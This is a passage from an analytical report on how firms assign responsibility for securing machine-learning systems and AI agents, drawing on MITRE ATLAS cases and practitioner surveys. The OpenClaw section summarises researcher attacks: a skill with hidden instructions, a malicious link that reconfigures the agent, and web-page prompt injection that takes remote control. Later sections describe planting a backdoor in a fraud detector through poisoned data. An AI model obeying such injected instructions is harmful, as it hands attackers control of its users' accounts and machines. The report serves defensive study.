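A firm can repeat the mapping with any ATLAS case that resembles its own systems. It is best to write down people's names rather than departments, and then to ask each person to produce the log in question. A cell with no name is a gap, and a cell with two names may also be one if each person expects the other to act.

Another analyst could reasonably fill in the Azure table differently. If one cloud team ran the network, the storage and the interface, most of the asterisks would disappear, but that team would still need a data scientist at steps 5 and 8. The second half of the attack would be easier to connect with the first if the security team already received the query logs. The number of handovers depends on how a firm is organised, so the table doesn't measure how dangerous the attack is, and a firm can't simply copy it.

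The mapping is also limited by the case it relies on, in which Microsoft attacked its own service and supplied the account of what happened. Like MITRE's other case studies, it shows that an attack can happen this way, here through both teams' areas, but not how often such attacks occur.

### The further parties an agent brings in

Responsibility for an agent may be less clear than it was for Microsoft's Azure service, because an employee can install an agent without asking the security team or the ML team. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can work on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. Users can connect it to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can extend it with "skills", add-ons written by other people and shared through a public marketplace. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* covers all of these parts.

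MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on OpenClaw, dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026. Security researchers carried out all four. The last column of the table is again this report's analysis.

| Date | What the researchers did | Who else could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of control panels open to the internet, reached passwords and keys for connected services, and gave the agent commands through its chat window | The people who installed the agents; staff who manage identities and passwords |
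| 26 January | Shared a skill containing hidden instructions that could run code on the user's computer | The skill marketplace; the employee who chose the skill |
| 1 February | Showed that one click on a link could change the agent's settings and take over the computer | OpenClaw's developers; the employee who clicked |
| 3 February | Hid instructions in a web page that gave them lasting remote control of the agent | OpenClaw's developers; whoever decided what the agent may do |

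Many large firms have identity staff who create accounts, decide what each account can reach, and close it when its user leaves. MITRE recommends much the same for agents. An agent that acts for an employee should have its own identity, no more rights than the employee, and an end date. This is sound advice, but it works only if the identity staff know about the agent. If a recruiter installs OpenClaw to help with the week's CVs and enters her own passwords, the agent's actions may appear in the logs as hers, and an analyst who sees her account copying personnel files at midnight would suspect her first.

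People outside the firm make the agent's tools. In the second attack, the researchers also exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's interface to make their skill look trustworthy, and MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. It doesn't say how many came from real users, but a firm whose employees rely on download counts is trusting strangers to have checked the skill. According to MITRE, skills ran with all of the agent's privileges and could write directly to its memory.

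The employee who installed the agent has unknowingly taken on the jobs of choosing a supplier, setting permissions and deciding whether the control panel is exposed to the internet. The third attack also requires her to click. The flaw behind it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253, so in principle the security team can treat it like any other flaw. The team would find every copy of the software and install the corrected version, but it can only do this for copies it knows about.

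### Techniques that many attack paths share

MITRE drew the four attacks as one graph, with techniques as points and lines showing which technique leads to which. It lists direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration among the techniques that recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". The idea is attractive for a firm that can't defend everything, because one defence at a shared point might stop several attacks, and the firm would know which jobs to assign first.

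A technique is a chokepoint if every path from the attacker's starting point to the goal runs through it, so that blocking it stops the attack. MITRE's argument is about frequency, and a common technique isn't necessarily a chokepoint. Prompt injection is common, but MITRE's summary of the third attack doesn't mention it. The link in that attack worked by changing the agent's settings, so a firm that had put all its effort into filtering malicious instructions could still have lost control of that computer. The use of the agent's tools is closer to a chokepoint, because an attacker usually needs the agent to do something.

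The four attacks are also limited evidence of what criminals will do, because researchers carried out all of them, within ten days and on one product. MITRE uses a technique's maturity as a proxy for its likelihood, which has the weakness already noted for the matrix as a whole. Still, using the shared techniques to decide what to work on first is better than having no guide, and probably better than starting with the first column of the matrix.

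MITRE's entries don't specify who does the work. In February, MITRE listed no mitigation for changing an agent's configuration and marked the entry as still under investigation. For tool misuse, it recommends tighter permissions and a person's approval before risky actions. At the recruiter's firm, the identity staff could set the permissions and the head of personnel could name the approver, but only if someone has the authority to impose both controls on an agent the recruiter installed on her own.

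A similar job goes undone in the Azure case. Once a firm has filled in the table, anyone can see that the security team should tell the ML platform engineers when a model has leaked. But a manager with authority over both teams still has to make the warning part of somebody's job and give the engineers time to act on it.

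## Why responsibility goes unassigned

Researchers who questioned security staff and ML practitioners in the years up to 2023 found half a dozen causes. People in both groups know too little about the attacks, and they have no way to test a model for weaknesses or notice an attack. Their teams seldom meet, and nobody's role formally includes ML security. Deadlines and accuracy take priority. Many people also believe that a software library or a supplier has already dealt with the problem. Effort alone can't explain the gap, because even a job as small as phoning the ML platform engineers about a leaked model can go unassigned.

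Most of this evidence predates the spread of large language models through ordinary firms, so it explains how the gap arose better than it shows how wide the gap is now.

### What 28 organisations said in 2020

The earliest figures come from the survey that Microsoft cited when it released its threat matrix. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. Most were in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, banking, government and cybersecurity. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some organisations, these two worked in the same team or were the same person.

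All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems was important to the business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their ML systems. Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

All of these organisations knew the security development lifecycle, a fixed set of security steps built into software development, and the larger ones followed it quite formally. They had a routine for assigning security work, but it was of little use to the people who built models.

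The paper gives two versions of its best-known figure. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lack the right tools to secure their ML systems. In the findings, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. The larger figure may count those three as lacking tools. Both come to nearly nine in ten, but 22 of 25 is safer to quote. Two other totals come to 29 instead of 28: the number of organisations in the table of industries, and the votes for the most damaging attack, although respondents could choose only one.

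The difference between 28 and six is better evidence of unassigned responsibility than the figure for tools. If an organisation calls a risk important but won't give anyone time to work on it, nobody there is fully responsible for it. This is an inference, because Kumar and colleagues did not report who answered for attacks on models. They also left out start-ups and interviewed mostly American and European organisations. They worked for Microsoft, and used the paper to argue for a catalogue of attacks like the one Microsoft helped to release later that year.

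Three later studies provide more evidence about the causes. Mink and colleagues asked their 21 interviewees what kept them from defending their models. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 interviewees to draw their systems and mark where an attack might come in. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected 139 answers to an anonymous questionnaire.

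| Study | Who took part | Main weakness on this question |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | ML developers and security staff at 28 organisations | No figures on who answers for the risk |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 managers, engineers and researchers at European firms with fewer than 200 employees | No large firms; two multinationals refused to take part |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners, about 35 of them academics without industry experience | Nobody could check the answers |
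| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists, engineers and others in similar jobs | No security staff |

The weakness in the last row matters most here. A data scientist who says that nobody protects the models may be unaware of work the security team is doing. Freelancers recruited through a platform may also know less than permanent staff about who is responsible for what inside a firm.

### Missing knowledge on both sides

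Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Their employers' security training covered passwords, phishing and file permissions instead. Several had learned of attacks on models only by chance, from a podcast or social media. The three who had encountered the subject at university could each name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in any detail.

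The security staff, by contrast, knew how attackers behave but not how models behave. One respondent in the 2020 survey called conventional attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on the organisation's models an "unknown unknown".

Partial knowledge of attacks also affects who people think should act. One of the 21 worked for a contractor whose customers reached its models through an open API. This person had heard of inputs designed to fool a model but believed an attacker would first have to get deep inside the company's servers. In fact, a customer could have built such inputs by sending queries and studying the answers. If the attack required a break-in, stopping it would be the security team's job, and the data scientist could reasonably leave it to them.

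A data science manager in banking said the modellers were not that concerned because the security team would be the first line of defence. But the bank's clients could send inputs to the models and read the outputs, so a dishonest client could have extracted information without breaking in anywhere.

Bieringer and colleagues found the same confusion between machine-learning attacks and ordinary security problems in small firms. When they asked about backdoors, one participant thought of malicious Python modules. Another began to discuss evasion and ended up talking about access keys.

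Teaching people about the attacks would probably help. In the questionnaire, the 40 participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning reported more protective measures at their organisations than the other 99 did (p = 0.0024, so unlikely to be chance). Those measures included general ones, such as documentation and incident response plans. The result also doesn't show whether knowledgeable staff push for protection or firms that already protect their models teach their staff about attacks.

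People who know about the attacks also don't always act on that knowledge. Some of the 21 interviewees wanted to learn more once the interviewers had explained the attacks. Others still thought the matter lay outside their field, and one regarded computer science and cybersecurity as completely separate. A data scientist in defence work said that companies supplying data had to hear from his team that the attacks were real, though their staff would remember having once read a paper about them.

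### No means of testing or monitoring

Only one of the 21 had tested a model's resistance to attack before release, and none monitored models in service for attacks. Most did test for other things. One team leader promised colleagues a treat if they could break a new model. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Such tests find accidental errors and may occasionally reveal a weakness, but they are a poor substitute for testing with inputs calculated to fool the model.

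Some also watched their models after release. One occasionally compared the current data with last month's, and another waited for the client to report errors. Such a comparison might reveal a large poisoning attack, because the data or the results would shift, but it would probably miss a single doctored input. A client's report would come only after the damage was done.

On an ordinary computer, the operating system records events such as the start of a new program and sends them to a central system, where security analysts look for anything odd. Kumar and colleagues found that analysts had no comparable view of ML systems. The researchers recommended that developers decide which activities in a system matter most, then attack the system themselves and check that each attack leaves a recognisable trace. Developers would have to start this work, but analysts would be its main users, so there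 is a good chance that neither group will plan for it.

It is hard to hold someone responsible for a risk that nobody can measure. A firm may judge its monitoring staff by how quickly they detect attacks, but it would have no detection times for attacks on models. A manager who took responsibility for model security could not show that the work was succeeding or notice if it was failing.

The lack of monitoring may also keep itself going. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more measures in place if participants had already seen someone get round an AI system there (p = 0.012). If firms act mainly after they have seen an attack, and can't see attacks without monitoring, many will never pay for monitoring. A correlation can't prove this sequence, but the sequence fits what people said in the interviews.

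Mink and colleagues list several freely available testing toolkits, but none of their participants knew of any. Part of the technical obstacle these participants faced was therefore another gap in knowledge.

### Teams that rarely meet

A backdoor introduced during data collection passes through several teams before it causes harm in production. Mink and colleagues argue that nobody can judge such a threat from one part of the process alone.

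Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred doctored payments to the records a bank uses to train its fraud detector. The data engineer checks that the records are complete and on time, and they are. The data scientist assumes they are safe because they are internal, trains the model and gets a good F1 score. Months later, payments that carry the attacker's trigger go through, and the monitoring team sees only approved payments. The engineer could have said which records came from outside, and the data scientist could have found out how few bad records it takes to plant a backdoor. The fraud investigators will eventually notice what the stolen payments have in common. Somebody has to put these facts together to recognise the attack.

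The interviewees described this separation in their own work. One data scientist received data from the client and trained on it without knowing whether the data engineers checked for security problems. A data engineer knew little about what others would build with the data. The banking manager had never worked on a project with the information security team and described the two groups as living in different worlds.

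Firms brought people together for lunchtime talks, programming contests and conferences, but nobody recalled a security colleague taking part or a session on attacks against models.

Responsibility also goes unassigned in firms too small for developers and security staff to be isolated from each other, so isolation can't be the whole explanation. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed only people at firms with fewer than 200 employees, and four of the 15 still considered attacks on models somebody else's concern. In the 2020 survey, where the developer and the security person were sometimes the same individual, none of the smaller businesses was ready to assign staff, though they may have had nobody to spare.

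### A duty that nobody wrote down

When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for security, one data scientist said nobody was. Only one of the 21 participants reported a dedicated team for attacks on models. The others had to guess, and their guesses included the company owner, the security programmer and the web developers.

Without instructions, people acted according to their own temperament. One had removed private information from a dataset without being asked, and another spoke of a code of honour. Several others did only what the existing rules required. Both attitudes are understandable, but a firm that relies on an employee's conscience loses that protection when the employee leaves.

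Written requirements seemed to work where they existed. Participants learned whatever their projects, certificates and clients demanded. One took security courses to convince large clients that the company cared about data privacy. Nearly all of these demands omitted attacks on models, because the clients and managers who wrote them had seldom heard of them. Only one participant, who worked in defence, could remember an assigned task that explicitly considered such attacks, and the team usually had to insist on this because the clients did not.

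People in small firms did some security work without seeing it as security. Eight of the 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues described doing something that would make a model harder to attack, often for a different reason. Some had people check the model's results. One sent uncertain cases back for a second round of training because this improved the model. Such measures are useful but easy to lose. An engineer who thinks a manual check exists only to catch ordinary mistakes may drop it once the model makes few of them, and others won't object if they don't know that it also stopped attackers.

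The evidence for this cause comes almost entirely from people on the ML side. Some of their firms may have had a policy that made the CISO answerable to the board for ML security, but such a policy would do little to protect a model if the people who train it had never heard of the policy.

### Deadlines, cost and lost accuracy

Other work took priority even for those who thought defence was a good idea. One engineer said short project schedules left neither time nor energy for it. A software engineer said it would take time to read as well as to program, since much of what he would need to know was in research papers. Another participant had tried to reproduce the results of such papers and never found it straightforward.

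Lost accuracy is an awkward drawback of a defence because it is certain and easy to see, whereas the benefit appears only if somebody attacks, and perhaps not even then without monitoring. For example, if a bank's fraud detector checked a million payments a month and a defence raised its error rate from 1% to 1.5%, it would make 5,000 more mistakes every month. Each mistake would either stop a legitimate payment or let a fraud through.

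An engineer thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if the alternative was the collapse of the project, but the analyst who spoke about the bank thought that any loss of accuracy was a loss of money. Both could be right about their own clients. The decision should be made by someone who can compare the two losses, and a data scientist usually sees only one of them.

Unlike the other causes, pressures such as deadlines can keep a duty from getting done even after somebody has assigned it. If the organisation names an owner but doesn't change the deadline, that person may still not have time to do the work.

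### The belief that somebody else has dealt with it

Many security analysts in the 2020 survey expected the standard libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, to resist attacks on models by design. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because analysts mostly deal with traditional software and assume that large companies such as Google and Facebook have tested what they publish.

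The assumption is sensible for ordinary software flaws. A library of this kind runs the calculations that train a model, and its publisher can make sure that a malformed file doesn't crash it or let an intruder run code. But if someone has poisoned the training data, which the publisher has never seen, the model will learn from the poisoned data even if the library is flawless.

Ten of the 28 organisations used ready-made ML services from a supplier, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms. A participant in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues thought that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data. But the data in that system came from users, who could upload poisoned examples through the normal upload process.

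Some ML practitioners only hoped to find a solution in a library or cloud service. Two of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed said they would look there first. This is reasonable, because a defence built into a popular library would reach far more people than a research paper. It becomes a problem when a firm stops looking because it assumes the defence is already there. What suppliers promise depends on their contracts.

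### Which causes remain now that the attacks are familiar

A security analyst would find it harder today to think of attacks on models as a future problem. Anyone can try prompt injection by typing a sentence, and job candidates can do it in a CV. MITRE now lists 45 techniques that attackers have used in real attacks. The finding that five of 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the subject is almost certainly out of date.

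Recent studies are less useful than their dates suggest. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in March 2023. It reports that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in ML. This finding is unsound because the question used to measure concern, as printed in the appendix, asks whether machine learning is essential in today's computing, and someone who has never worried about an attack could strongly agree with that.

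Other answers from the same survey are consistent with earlier findings. Five of the 12 respondents had encountered a security problem in an ML project, and about two-thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. The survey can't establish a trend because the sample is small and many respondents had ties to one university.

Kakkad and colleagues also worked with 15 students, most of whom specialised in information security. Nine had learned about attacks on websites through capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. The researchers then gave the students 15 minutes to poison the training data of a practice chatbot, and none succeeded. The puzzle may just have been too hard for the time allowed. Still, it seems that people could train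 for a career in security, and enjoy its practical side, without encountering these attacks.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. They write that cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes. Their experts ranked a shared collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching material as the most cost-effective step. This suggests that much of the missing knowledge now exists but hasn't reached the people who need it.

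Some of those authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that several of their recommendations could bring those companies business. They don't list the shared collection among those recommendations. A more serious limit is that they set out to find priorities for the whole field, so they don't measure how individual firms divide the work.

The evidence is thin, so what follows is a judgement about each cause. Lack of knowledge has probably eased more than the other causes, though unevenly. Someone who has talked a chatbot into breaking its rules knows that a language model can be fooled, but may not realise that an agent can follow instructions in a document it reads, or that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a few hundred malicious training documents.

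Monitoring may have become easier in one respect, because an analyst can read a log of what people typed into a language model, whereas the numbers that go into a fraud detector mean little to an outsider. But a strange sentence in a CV could be an attack, a joke or a bad translation, and the firm still has to pay someone to read it.

Familiarity doesn't change reporting lines or job descriptions, so there is little reason to think isolation and unwritten duties have gone away by themselves. These problems may now arise elsewhere in the organisation. A firm that rents a language model may have no ML team, so an ordinary software developer connects the model to the firm's systems. This could help, because many developers already work with product security. But when a recruiter installs an agent on her own, no technical team may be involved.

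Teams still face deadlines, but the drawbacks of defences have changed. Defending a classifier often makes it a little less accurate. An agent usually becomes less convenient or loses a function, which product owners notice at once. For example, the block on the recruiting tool keeps it from sending invitations.

Trust in suppliers has probably become harder to correct because it is now partly justified. The supplier of a language model can train it to resist hidden instructions, whereas the publisher of a software library couldn't do this for a customer's own model. But the supplier doesn't know which of a customer's systems, such as payroll, the model is connected to.

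### The case for putting phishing and malware first

One analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the organisation's main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". The analyst may have ranked these threats soundly, though the remark could also reflect ignorance of attacks on models.

Grosse and colleagues provide the best evidence for the sceptics. Of their 139 participants, 24 (17.3%) said someone had got round an AI system or process at work. The researchers then asked what had happened.

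| What the participants described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Some other conventional attack, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Only 3.6% of all participants described an attack on ML, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two involved image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants themselves questioned whether the errors were deliberate. Another participant described people spamming a recruitment system to improve their chances of getting a job. Another said that workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This is a form of poisoning, but a better relationship with the workers might have helped more than any technical defence.

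Participants also worried more about conventional security than about attacks on ML. They raised conventional security problems 35 times and attacks on ML 21 times when asked an open question about their most pressing AI security challenges, before the questionnaire mentioned any particular attack. About half thought it unlikely that they would become victims in the next 12 months.

Many participants had practical reasons for dismissing attacks. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that no outsider could reach the training data. One participant's organisation trained only on data from its own clinical studies. Others did not offer their models to outsiders, or replaced them so often that a copy would soon be worthless. Seven of the 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and one who worked in medicine could not see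 what anyone would gain by fooling the model.

Spending on ordinary security also protects models. The Azure exercise began with a valid login, and Anderson, who had seen such attacks from the inside, considered access control the most important protection. Researchers had broken many of the defences designed specifically for models. A firm that could fund only one security project in 2020 might well have protected its models best by improving its passwords.

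The main difficulty with this argument is that the firms could hardly have known how often they were attacked. If every firm whose model was attacked noticed, a reported share of 3.6% would mean that 3.6% were attacked. If only one in five noticed, the true share would be 18%. Nobody knows the actual detection rate, but it was probably low, since none of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed was monitoring for attacks. The academics in the sample may have lowered the reported share further, because some of them had no system in use to monitor.

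Attackers were also active in those years. The tens of thousands of attempts to deceive ID.me date from the second half of 2020. A participant at a cybersecurity firm told Bieringer and colleagues about common criminals who committed partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it. The interviews took place before the paper appeared in 2022, but their exact date is uncertain because the paper dates them to 2019 but also says that the pandemic moved them online.

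An error in p need not change the ranking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a successful phishing attack costs a firm £200,000 and has a 30% chance of happening in a year, so the expected loss is £60,000. An attack on the model would cost £100,000. If the 3.6% were a yearly rate, which is generous because the participants could report any past incident, the expected loss would be £3,600. At 18% it would be £18,000. Phishing ranks first either way, but £18,000 would pay for a fair amount of an engineer's time, and the firm can't tell which figure is closer to the truth until someone keeps records.

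The sceptics were probably right about firms that used a model internally, on data they had collected themselves. Their case was weaker where attackers gain directly from fooling the model, as in fraud detection, identity checks and malware filtering. About a third of the organisations in the 2020 survey were in cybersecurity, where attackers have a strong incentive to do so.

An organisation needs someone to rank its security risks, even if its current priorities are correct. The 22 organisations without the right tools were asking for guidance; they had not examined the risk and chosen to accept it. One bank wanted to protect the information in its models but had no plan for doing so. The employer with the recruiting tool may be right to put phishing first in this year's budget, but it still needs someone to make that decision and to review it before the tool starts sending invitations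 without a recruiter's approval.

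## Who firms say is responsible

Since 2025, several organisations have surveyed firms about who is responsible for securing AI, with conflicting results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, ran a survey for Google and reported in *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) that the security team takes the lead in 53% of organisations. Acuvity, which sells AI security software, reported in the same year that the chief information security officer is in charge in 14.5% of firms. In Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report*, the chief information officer, who runs a firm's computer systems, came first with 29%. In Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), the most common answer, at 56%, was that several teams share the job.

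Two other surveys asked firms about their arrangements rather than who the owner is. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey by IANS, which sells research and advice to security executives, and Artico Search, which recruits them. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) presents a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company.

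In the table, quotation marks show the exact wording of a question. The other questions are paraphrases.

| Survey and date | Who answered | Question | Answers | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance and Google, summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Which team leads the protection of AI | Security team 53% | Google sells AI models, cloud services and security products |
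| Acuvity, 2025, in Supply & Demand Chain Executive | Not given in the magazine's account | Who owns AI security | CIO 29%, chief data officer 17%, infrastructure teams 15%, CISO 14.5% | AI security software |
| Pentera, December 2025 | 300 senior IT and security executives at US firms with at least 3,000 employees | "Who owns the security of your AI ecosystem within your organization?" | Shared 56%, security team 20%, IT or infrastructure 16%, outside provider 6%, application or R&D team 2%, no defined owner 1% | Security testing |
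| IANS and Artico Search, April to May 2026, in Lagonsin | 113 CISOs | Whether ownership of AI governance is clearly defined | Yes: 74% of CISOs optimistic about managing AI risk, 40% of pessimists | Research, advice and recruitment |
| SANS, published July 2026, in Bromiley | 536 security and IT practitioners; 57 security leaders in a separate group | Whether the organisation has a formal AI risk management programme | Yes: 50% of leaders, 36% of practitioners | Training |

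### Why the answers differ

Respondents probably took the questions to be about different kinds of ownership. Taking the lead in protecting AI sounds like doing the work, but two senior executives top Acuvity's ranking, which suggests that its respondents were thinking of who is accountable. Both results could be true of the same firm, because in many firms the CISO reports to the CIO, so the security team may do the work while the CIO is accountable for it.

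Pentera also let respondents choose "shared responsibility". An executive whose security team leads but depends on ML platform engineers could truthfully choose that answer and also tell the Cloud Security Alliance that the security team leads. Pentera concludes that in most firms no single team has full accountability, and that this makes gaps more likely. That is a fair warning about teams, but a firm can divide the work among four teams and still have one executive who answers for the result. Pentera's figures don't show how many firms have such an executive.

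The answers in the table don't show who is allowed to accept a risk. The CISO at the employer with the recruiting tool could tell Pentera that responsibility is shared and tell IANS that ownership is clearly defined, even if the product owner could still launch the tool without a recruiter's check.

The respondents' jobs may also affect the results. A researcher at the alliance said in Techstrong TV's *AI Security* that its respondents came mainly from its own audience, people already interested in cloud security, who might overstate the security team's role. But Pentera also questioned only IT and security executives, and just 20% of them named the security team alone, so the respondents' profession can't explain the difference between the two surveys. A more serious problem is that none of the sponsors describes a sample of data scientists or ML engineers. Mink and colleagues interviewed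 only people on the ML side. Nobody seems to have asked both groups in the same firms the same question about ownership.

"AI security" can also refer to different systems. Futurum Group's *Closing the AI Confidence Gap* (2026) separates "workforce AI", which includes the AI tools that staff use, from "workload AI", the applications, models and agents that a firm runs on cloud infrastructure. Acuvity's respondents worried mostly about workforce AI. Half expected to lose data through generative AI tools within a year, and 49% expected an incident involving "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. The CIO usually looks after office software, so unsurprisingly the CIO came first.

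The alliance's respondents also worried more about data than about models. When asked for their top security concern, 52% named data exposure, 12% damage to a model's integrity and 10% data poisoning. A firm's own model can leak data too, so these answers don't separate the two kinds of AI. The alliance's 2024 survey already had this problem. According to TechRepublic's *Google Cloud/Cloud Security Alliance Report*, some of its questions specified generative AI and others referred to AI in general. Pentera's phrase "AI ecosystem" could cover everything from an employee's chatbot to a bank's fraud detector. A bank might leave the first to the CIO and the second to its data scientists, but an executive answering Pentera had to give one answer for both.

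The figures in the table therefore don't show who usually looks after a model that a firm trained itself. Other figures suggest that most security teams now have some responsibility for AI, though not necessarily for protecting models. Bromiley reports that 76% of security teams have a governance role for AI across the organisation, up from 68% in 2025. In a survey by RH-ISAC, a body through which retailers and hotels share security information, 70% of CISOs said AI had become part of their responsibilities, according to Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk*. RH-ISAC isn't a vendor, so it has less to gain from the result than most of the sponsors.

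### What the sponsors stand to gain

Google paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Pentera sells the kind of testing it describes as necessary. The SANS Institute (2026) names 14 sponsors for its survey, including Google, Microsoft and several security companies. It also recommends more training, which it sells.

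Artico's Steve Martano contrasts the IANS survey, in which CISOs speak for themselves, with research based on feedback from vendors. He has a point, but CISOs have interests too. They report that confidence goes with a full team and control of the budget, both of which most of them would like to have. IANS, whose customers are security executives, had already argued in *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) that the AI mission belongs to the CISO.

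This affects which questions the sponsors ask and which results they put in a press release, but it doesn't make the percentages false. Outsiders can rarely check either choice.

HiddenLayer, a company that sells products for protecting AI models, claims that 73% of firms have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls (HiddenLayer, 2026). Its press release mentions a survey of 250 IT and security leaders but doesn't include the question they answered. The web page for the same report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), refers to research from more than 500 security professionals, without explaining the difference.

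In the previous edition, HiddenLayer reported that 76% of organisations had an "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. A debate isn't necessarily a conflict, so the drop from 76% to 73% after the wording changed doesn't show that anything improved. People who share responsibility for AI security can still disagree over it, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that those firms have no owner. Only 1% of Pentera's respondents said their firm had none. Disagreement was evidently common among HiddenLayer's respondents, but 73% is not a reliable estimate for firms in general.

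### Who pays

In Pentera's survey, 1% of respondents had a separate budget for AI security. Another 78% paid for it from a broader security category, such as application or cloud security, and 21% had no such budget but expected to add one within a year. HiddenLayer, however, reports that 91% of organisations added AI security budgets for 2025. The two results are compatible only if HiddenLayer's respondents also counted money set aside within larger budgets.

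The same probably applies to the CISOs in the IANS survey, many of whom said they controlled "the AI security budget". If few firms have a separate budget for AI security, many of these CISOs must control a larger one that they can use for it. This lets them move money quickly, but defences for a model then compete with defences against phishing for the same money every year.

Firms may lack expertise more than money. When Pentera asked executives for the two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% named a lack of in-house expertise and 48% a lack of visibility into how the firm uses AI. Only 17% named a limited budget. Most also expected to spend more on security in 2026 because of AI, but 64% expected to do so without hiring anyone. A firm that buys a monitoring tool without hiring still needs someone who can tell an attack on a model from an ordinary error.

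### Executives and practitioners

In the SANS survey, half of leaders but only 36% of practitioners said their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception because both groups answered an identically worded question. He suggests that the programmes exist mainly on paper, or that the two groups mean different things by "formal". The second explanation has some support, since some leaders who reported a formal programme also said they were in the early stages of writing a policy.

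A simpler possibility is that the leaders, who were a separate group, worked for different organisations from the practitioners. If more of them came from large companies, more of them would have had a programme to report.

The group of leaders was also small, at 57 people. If both groups were random samples and everybody answered, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.50 × 0.50/57 + 0.36 × 0.64/536), or about 0.07. The usual 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 14-point difference, would then run from almost zero to 28 percentage points. The survey provides some evidence that leaders and practitioners differ, but not a precise estimate of how much.

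A paid press release on TechRound (2026) describes a similar gap. Heimdal, a security company, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States. Among the Americans, 29% of senior executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who managed that risk. The British figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal calls this a divide "inside the same organisations", but the release doesn't state whether executives and staff from the same firms took part.

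The two surveys at least point in the same direction, and the gap is plausible because an engineer may never have seen a policy that the CISO signed. The gap is a reason to be careful with the IANS figures on clear ownership, which come from CISOs alone. A firm can check its own position in a morning by separately asking the CISO and an ML engineer who would decide to take a compromised model out of service.

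### What goes with confidence about future risk

IANS and Artico asked CISOs how they felt about managing AI risk over the next 24 months, then compared the optimists with the pessimists.

| What the CISO reported | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership has a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| Ownership of AI governance is clearly defined | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
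| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |

CISOs separately rated present risk on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 3.7 among those with mature AI security programmes and 7.8 among those with immature ones. Nick Kakolowski, research director at IANS, said how organisations feel about today's risk has little bearing on their confidence about the future. He attributed long-term confidence to clear accountability, leaders who understand the issue, and a security team with the capacity and budget to act.

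The list is sensible and matches what ML practitioners in earlier interviews said was missing. But the survey measured how CISOs felt, and a confident CISO may be wrong. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), which uses data from 113 CISOs, reports that 66% of organisations had a dedicated AI policy, but only 19% had defences against prompt injection and about 71% had never tested their AI systems by attacking them.

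The figure for testing also depends on how the survey question is worded. Only 4% of Pentera's respondents had no AI-related scenario in their security tests, but the scenarios Pentera listed included phishing messages written by AI, which test a firm's staff rather than its models.

Each respondent also reported both of the things being compared, so a cheerful CISO may have described the leadership, the staffing and the future more favourably. A rich firm may afford a full security team, a clear division of duties and good defences, in which case naming an owner might add little. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if boards give larger budgets to CISOs who sound confident. With only 113 respondents, some of the percentages may represent very few people. If 33 respondents were pessimists, for example, the 9% of pessimists with a full team would be three CISOs.

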